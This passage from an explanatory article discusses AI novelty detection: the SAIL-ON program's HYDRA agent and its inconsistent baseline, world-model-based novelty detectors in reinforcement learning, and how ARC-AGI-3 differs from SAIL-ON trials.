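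Chao and colleagues also describe the baseline agent inconsistently, in one place as HYDRA without detection and repair and in another as the simulators' own planners. Only a comparison with the first would isolate the effect of HYDRA's novelty handling. The baseline agent destroyed the target in every normal battle, including in the two campaigns where HYDRA sometimes failed, which suggests that the two agents differed in other ways too.

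### Detecting novelty with a learned model

Developers had to write HYDRA's model of each domain by hand. Many newer reinforcement learning agents instead learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues built novelty detectors for such agents in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2025). Mark Riedl, one of the researchers, had led Georgia Tech's SAIL-ON team.

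Their detectors compare the state that the world model predicted with the state that the agent then observed. The difference serves as a novelty score, and a bound on this score separates ordinary prediction errors from signs of a change. For example, if a model had learned how a key opens a door, it would predict an open door, and the observation would differ if the door stayed shut.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in simple grid worlds, Atari video games and simulated control tasks, and reported advantages over both standard novelty detectors and existing detectors for reinforcement learning. They ran these tests themselves, so the results are not comparable with scores from SAIL-ON's sealed tests.

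With a learned model, developers don't have to describe every domain, but adaptation can be harder. HYDRA can correct its value for gravity because its model stores gravity as a separate number. A neural network usually spreads such knowledge across many connections, so an agent can tell from a large prediction error that something has changed, but not what to correct. The network's predictions are also imperfect in the normal world, so the detector has to ignore those errors without missing small changes, as the CartPole agent had to.

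### Learning a new game and noticing a change in an old one

SAIL-ON's scores are weak evidence of what AI systems can do now, because they come from agents tested while the program ran. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3 from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures a related skill. It puts an agent in unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve, and gives no instructions, so the agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing.

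Learning a new game in this way is a different problem from the one in a SAIL-ON trial.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | SAIL-ON trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows at the start | It has to learn the game | It already plays the game well |
| When the rules become unfamiliar | From the first move | At an unannounced point, after normal play |
| Effect of existing habits | The agent has none for this game | They may keep it playing by the old rules |
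| Effect of a false alarm | Not measured | It spoils the trial |

Suppose touching a blue square opens a door in a game. A newcomer tries different squares until the door opens, while an experienced player goes straight to the blue one. If the square then starts working only half the time, the newcomer learns that as the rule, but the experienced player has to decide whether the first failure was an accident or a sign that the game has changed.

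Evaluators could test current models on what SAIL-ON measured by letting a model master a game and then secretly changing a rule in only some runs. They would count false alarms as well as detections, and compare the model's play with a baseline agent's. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 would suggest that a model could learn the new rule once it started looking for one, but not that it would notice that the rule had changed.
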